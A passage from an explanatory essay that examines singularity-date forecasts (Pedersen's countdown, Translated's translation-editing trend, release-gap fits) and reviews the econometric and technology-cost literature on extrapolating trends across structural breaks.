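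The first half is much weaker, because Pedersen's capability measures could hardly have shown acceleration. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the corrected scores of the models he mentions were already between 88% and 92%. He says himself that a hyperbola is the wrong shape for a test near its ceiling. Tokens per dollar is expressed as a logarithm, so a straight line there already means exponential growth. Two data points are also too few to show whether a trend is curving.

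More direct measurements contradict his view. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, and its growth may have sped up since 2024. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI developments, reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found its models improving at about twice the previous rate, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. One doubling of the rate doesn't establish a pole, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that machines are improving steadily while people accelerate.

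Pedersen clearly doesn't mean the date seriously. He calls the project "unhinged" and says he won't let "epistemological humility interfere with a perfectly good timer". Von Foerster's Friday the 13th was a similar joke. But Pedersen's caveats are careful, and he does seem to mean his argument about society. He thinks the pole marks the time when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines, and that the trouble has already begun. His evidence is layoffs, delays to the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, and the concentration of the stock market in a few companies tied to AI.

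Some of this may be true, but none of it comes from the fit. The number of papers specialists write about emergence is very weak evidence of whether a parliament can pass a law. The layoffs are also weaker evidence than they sound. Employers explicitly blamed AI for about 55,000, or 5%, of the 1.1 million layoffs they announced in 2025. Pedersen says these troubles are a description of 2026 and not a prediction for 2034, so whether they are real doesn't depend on the date.

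Only Shepherd's reply led Pedersen to change his data. Other readers argued online mostly about jobs, regulation and the effects of believing in a singularity. Some accepted Pedersen's claim that only people are accelerating, though it deserved more scrutiny than the countdown did.

### One second per word

*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, from the Rome translation company Translated, uses a single indicator that does measure a machine's performance. The indicator is how many seconds per word professional translators need to check and correct a machine's suggestion. The data cover more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators.

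According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023. The decline was nearly linear, at about 0.2 seconds a year, and at that rate the average would reach 1 second in around five years. A professional needs one second per word to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. Translated defines the singularity as the moment when a machine's translation can be checked just as quickly.

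The measure is good in some ways. It reflects real work, and a translator's time captures errors that automatic scores miss, such as a single wrong character that takes a while to spot. The target also comes from human performance, so it isn't arbitrary.

But the trend has to break at the very point that interests the company. If the line continued, editing would take no time at all by about 2033, although somebody would still have to read the words. After subtracting one second for reading, the time spent on corrections fell from 2.5 seconds to 1. If it had shrunk by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, it would still be about half a second in 2028 and would never reach zero. Translated's data fit the straight line better so far, which surprised the company. Its tentative explanation is that each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, data and better algorithms,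 and that the industry has kept supplying them. If that is right, the straight line will continue only as long as the supply keeps growing.

The sample is also odd because Translated left out sentences that needed no edits, on the grounds that they contain no information about editing time. As machines improve, more sentences drop out, and the rest are the ones the machine got wrong. With perfect machine translation, there would be none left to measure. The company also limited the sample to six major languages and removed anything that took more than ten seconds per word, so we can learn little from the trend about the hardest work.

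When the average reaches one second, translators would find it as easy to check a machine's work as a good colleague's. That would matter a great deal to them and their clients, but nothing would become infinite or too fast to follow. MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022) reports the company's much larger claim, that the singularity is the point at which AI equals human intelligence. The editing data can't support that claim, because a program could translate contracts perfectly and still be unable to plan a research project.

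The company's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, told TNW that the point would come within the decade for the ten main languages and texts of average difficulty. He added that it had already come in some specialised fields, and that for some rare languages "it may never come". These qualifications are sensible for a forecast about translation, but they mean that no single date would apply to all languages and texts.

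In March 2026, OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* repeated the forecast but put the singularity around 2030, compared with 2028 in the original report. The outlet may only have reused an old estimate, so the later date is poor evidence that progress slowed.

### A new model every second

The gaps between model releases seem closer to the idea of a singularity, because they resemble the shrinking gaps between milestones. One parody of AI forecasting fits a logarithmic curve to OpenAI's numbered models after GPT-4, leaving out GPT-4.1 because it came out after GPT-4.5. On that curve, OpenAI releases a new model every day by September 2032 and every second by 2048, and the singularity, according to the parody, is presumably somewhere in between.

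Between those two dates the gap shrinks 86,400-fold, so it halves about once a year. It never reaches zero, so this curve has no pole. But if the gap instead fell from 180 days to 120 over two years and kept falling by 30 days a year, it would reach zero four years later, and the curve would have a pole. An analyst would see a straight line if she plotted the days between those releases, and a hyperbola if she used the same dates to plot releases per year.

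Neither version measures how much better each model is. A company decides what counts as a new model and when to release it, so it could reach one release a day by numbering every small update, as many websites already change their software daily. The endpoint would amount to a singularity only if each model did most of the work of building a substantially better one, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Checking for that requires measuring how much the models contribute to the research, which can't be determined from release dates.

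## What is known about extrapolating across structural breaks

Every singularity date assumes that the relationships behind the past data will hold. Economists have spent decades studying what happens when this assumption fails, because their forecasts fail so often. They have found ways to correct their forecasts quickly after a structural break, but almost no way to predict one. Forecasts of technology costs have a more encouraging record, and simple trends often remain useful for ten or twenty years.

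### Trends and their conditions

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument against extrapolating history in *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published as articles in 1944 and 1945. He attacked the idea that history follows laws of development that people can use to predict its course. For Popper, a law states what happens whenever certain conditions hold. In his example, a thread of a particular kind breaks if it carries more than one pound. Predicting that a given thread will break also requires knowing that it is of that kind and that a two-pound weight hangs from it.

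A trend only describes what has happened so far. Popper accepted that people can explain some trends, but added that "their persistence depends on the persistence of certain specific initial conditions" (quoted on the blog Farnam Street). He complained that believers in historical laws were bad at imagining the conditions under which a trend would stop.

The 1960 population formula could hold only while couples kept having about as many children as before, and they didn't. Popper noted that the conditions a trend depends on may themselves be trends. METR's time horizon has grown while AI companies have multiplied their spending on computing, so anyone who extends the time horizon trend is also relying on that spending to keep growing.

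Trends can still be useful, since the conditions they depend on can last for centuries. A forecaster can use Popper's argument to decide what to check, but not to estimate how often conditions change.

One reason economic relationships change is that they depend on how people behave, and people adjust their behaviour to government policy. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted in Rossi, 2019, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*). A well-known case is the Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation. The economist Tabor writes in *Fixed Models in a Changing World* that researchers who look for breaks in this curve often find several, and that its slope depends on how the central bank behaves.

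People can also react to the forecast itself. Rossi mentions a study in which some stock-trading rules stopped working soon after publication. Von Foerster and colleagues hoped their forecast would persuade people to control births.

The Lucas critique is easy to overuse. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, point to a lack of empirical evidence for it and suggest that people may use simple forecasting rules that adjust to new policies automatically. Most of the slowdown in population growth would have happened without a policy, but it still fits a broader version of Lucas's point, because the progress that had sped up population growth also led couples to have fewer children.

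### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

Traditional forecasting theory assumed that economists had a good model and that the economy's structure would stay much the same. If so, the model that best fits past data should forecast best, and its past errors should be a good guide to its future ones. Hendry and Clements report that neither is reliably true. At Norway's central bank, for example, crude extrapolations that fitted past data poorly were more accurate than the bank's own model up to a year ahead, but less accurate at three years.

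Hendry and Clements list nine sources of forecast error, including bad data, poor estimates and random shocks. They find that the worst is a shift in the constant part of a model, its long-run mean or trend.

Suppose a model has an economy growing by 3% in a normal year, plus half a point for every point by which investment exceeds its usual 20% of output. If the real effect of investment rises from half a point to a full point, the forecasts will be too low when investment is above 20% and too high when it is below. These errors average out to zero. But if normal growth falls from 3% to 1%, every forecast will be two points too high until someone corrects the model's figure for normal growth.

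*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that leaving investment out of the model would make the economist's forecasts less accurate but not systematically wrong, as long as average investment stayed the same. Many standard models worsen the errors caused by a shift in the mean, because economists build them to return to the old average. After average growth falls from 3% to 1%, such a model keeps predicting a recovery to 3%.

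A curve fitted only against time consists entirely of a trend, so a singularity date drawn from it is fully exposed to the most damaging kind of shift, a shift in the trend.

### A slope that changes once

Suppose a quantity starts at zero and rises by 10 a year, and a forecaster expects something important to happen when it reaches 200. It reaches 100 in year 10 but then rises by only 4 a year, so it won't reach 200 until year 35. The table shows the year each of four methods would give for reaching 200.

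| Forecast made in | Original line | New line through all the data | Old slope from latest value | Latest yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| Year 11 | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 21 | Year 35 |
| Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 23 | Year 23 | Year 35 |
| Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 27 | Year 26 | Year 35 |

In year 10 all four methods are wrong by fifteen years, because the data lie on a perfectly straight line and show no sign of the change.

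After the break, refitting the line to all the data helps only slowly, because the ten old years outweigh the few new ones. The fourth column uses an intercept correction, which shifts the line up or down to pass through the latest value but keeps the old slope. The last column uses differencing, which means working with changes instead of levels. Here it assumes that next year's change will equal last year's, and it finds the right date within a year.

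An intercept correction can do equally well if the forecaster applies it to the yearly change. If the old model predicts a rise of 10, and the same prediction was 6 too high last year, she subtracts 6 and forecasts a rise of 4. Castle and colleagues show that differencing a fitted model is the same as adding its latest error to the next forecast.

But such methods also react to noise. Suppose the slope hasn't changed, but someone records the value for year 11 as 106 instead of 110. The original line still gives year 20, while extrapolating from the latest yearly change gives year 27.

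Castle and colleagues found both effects in British data. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of growth forecasts one quarter ahead and unemployment forecasts one year ahead.

| Forecast | Model as fitted | With correction or differencing |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2008–2011, from past growth alone | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| Annual growth, 2008–2011, also using inflation and interest rates | 2.04 | 1.14 |
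| Unemployment, 2009–2014, first model | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, 2009–2014, second model | 1.08 | 1.37 |

When growth collapsed in the 2008 recession, corrections for structural breaks reduced the errors in growth forecasts by more than 40%. Unemployment rose surprisingly little, so there was no break to correct, and the same techniques made unemployment forecasts about a quarter worse.

The model that forecast annual growth worst was among the best at fitting the past. It included extra terms for earlier breaks and outliers, and its typical forecast error was 2.62 points. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, explains why this can happen. Economists can add a shock to their models once it has occurred, so they can explain the past better than they can forecast the future.

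These corrections work because economists make a new forecast every quarter or year. A singularity date decades away benefits from them only if its author keeps revising it. For instance, restarting Roodman's curve from the economy's actual growth in the 2010s, a kind of intercept correction, moves the date from 2047 to around 2070. Differencing would remove the date altogether, since it would turn the curve into an exponential.

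### The record for technology costs

The best evidence that trends can last comes from the falling costs of technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared five forecasting formulas by backtesting them on these data, producing 37,745 forecast errors.

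Of the formulas tested, Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as accurate.

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast errors in powers of ten and found that the square root of the error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. The next table converts these errors into more familiar terms. Its last column assumes that the cost falls by 10% a year, roughly the rate for solar modules since 1980.

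| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Equivalent error in the date of reaching a target cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10 months |
| 5 | 22% | 2 years |
| 10 | 50% | 4 years |
| 20 | Factor of 2.8 | 10 years |

A ten-year error in a twenty-year forecast is large, but the forecast would still help an investor judge which technologies were likely to become cheap.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around a forecast of a technology's cost should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the cost changes each year by its average percentage plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only the previous five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead.

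In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated slope. The two are equal when τ equals m, so the slope becomes the bigger problem once a forecast reaches further ahead than its data reach back. For a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80. With thirty yearly changes, they are 20 and 13.

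When Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They could then attach probabilities to their forecasts, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Some technologies in the data went through structural breaks, so the measured forecast errors include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Popper or Lucas ruled out extrapolation. Expert judgement isn't obviously better than extrapolation. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

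The record probably makes forecasting look a little more accurate than it was, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether its cost had fallen. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which improvements would last. Nuclear power, whose cost rose, was one of the 13 technologies they dropped. However, they report that their basic results don't depend much on which data they include.

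### From falling costs to a pole

The successful technology forecasts used exponential trends or close variants, so these hindcasts did not test forecasts of a pole. They also covered years or decades, not centuries. Farmer and Lafond suggest that even Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years, because computing has improved faster than exponentially over longer periods. This faster improvement supports Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time is shrinking, but it doesn't establish a pole.

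Pooling dozens of technologies also gave the researchers many separate tests. But there is only one world population and one world economy, and nobody has a collection of hyperbolic growth trends that have ended from which to learn how such trends usually end.

A mistake about feedback also causes much larger forecast errors on a hyperbola. If a forecaster expects a growth rate of 3% a year to rise in proportion to size, but it stays at 3%, the forecast is only about 6% too high after ten years but about four times the actual value after thirty.

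The technology record is more relevant to METR's exponential, at least over the next few years, but the researchers tested forecasts of costs, not of the length of tasks that a machine can complete. METR's trend since 2024 covers only about two years, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, around 70% of the expected squared error in a five-year forecast would come from error in estimating the slope. The noisy measurements that METR cautions about add further uncertainty, as does the recent finding that curves that imply very different futures fit its data equally well.

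### Backtests, more data and rival curves

A forecaster can use a backtest to check whether a curve does more than fit the past. Nagy and colleagues dropped a sixth formula, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, because it fit past costs well but made large and erratic forecasting errors. But a backtest can't detect a break that comes after the data end, which is why the backtest for Charlemagne gave so little protection.

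An average score can also hide how forecast errors change over time. In Rossi's account, the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades, so averaging over the whole period would partly cancel the errors. It is better to report the errors in date order. Roodman did this and found that output since 1990 had consistently fallen short of his model's predictions.

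Using several datasets answers the objection that a date relies on one doubtful source. This works best when the datasets' errors are independent, but population estimates are often copied from one another, and milestone lists share a bias towards recent events. Disagreement between datasets can be more informative than agreement. Roodman's date moved by decades when he changed the data series, which revealed uncertainty that his main result didn't show. But even many datasets will give a misleading date if the trend itself breaks.

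Fitting rival curves answers the objection that a forecaster who fits only a hyperbola is bound to find a pole. It may not protect against a structural break, because different formulas often fail together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of Moore's and Wright's laws and found that they nearly always had the same direction and a similar size. Nagy and colleagues had explained that the laws are so alike because production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, both give the same cost curve.

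Some forecasters average the predictions of rival models, which can help if a break affects each model differently. In the British tests by Castle and colleagues, the average never ranked first or second. Averaging makes even less sense when one model has a pole, because the average of a finite number and an infinite one is infinite. A forecaster would do better to state how probable she thinks each curve is.

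### Allowing for a break

A forecaster can also state the chance that the trend will end. If the chance of a break is p each year, the chance that the trend survives n years is (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of a break | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

Von Foerster's formula had to hold for about 67 years. If the risk of a structural break was 2% a year, the chance of the formula holding that long was 26%. His margin of 5.5 years assumed that no break would occur, and stating this chance would have answered the main objection to that margin.

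Choosing p is difficult because trends lasting centuries have very few past breaks to count. Castle and colleagues label around ten booms, crashes and policy changes on a chart of British growth from 1955 to 2011, but not all of them would count as breaks in such a long trend. Tabor argues that treating a period as stable is a factual claim, which economists rarely check. Checking it would at least give a forecaster some grounds for a low p.

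Even a good estimate of p doesn't show whether a break would bring a date closer or push it back. The possible speed-up in AI progress in 2024, for example, would bring it closer. Castle and colleagues set six requirements for forecasting a particular break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it in time. The model must already use that information, there must be a workable way to select the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. They think it will often be impossible to meet all six.

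Modelling the mechanism comes closest to answering Popper's objection, because the forecaster has to state which conditions must persist. A population model with separate birth and death rates would have shown in 1960 that falling death rates couldn't speed up growth forever. To answer Lucas's objection as well, the model would have needed to include people's reasons for having children.

Understanding the causes doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Hendry and Clements show that after a structural break, a model that includes the right causes can forecast worse than one that includes none. For the same reason, a failed forecast doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism was wrong. A detailed mechanism also requires estimating more numbers, and changing a single one can move the date by decades, as in the AI Futures Model.

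A forecaster can publish a distribution instead of a single year to avoid false precision. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Farmer and Lafond could check the widths of their ranges against thousands of actual forecast errors, but nobody can do that for singularity dates. Hendry and Clements also warn that ranges calculated from a model can be seriously misleading when the structure shifts.

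A distribution of singularity dates is much more useful when the forecaster combines it with the chance of a structural break. Suppose someone accepts Roodman's median of 2047 on the condition that his trend holds, but gives it only a 40% chance of holding that long. Her probability of an explosion in output along his curve by 2047 should then be about 20%, not 50%. She can add the chance of an explosion by another route, such as AI that automates research, but she may still have no median date, because she could think it more likely than not that output will never explode.
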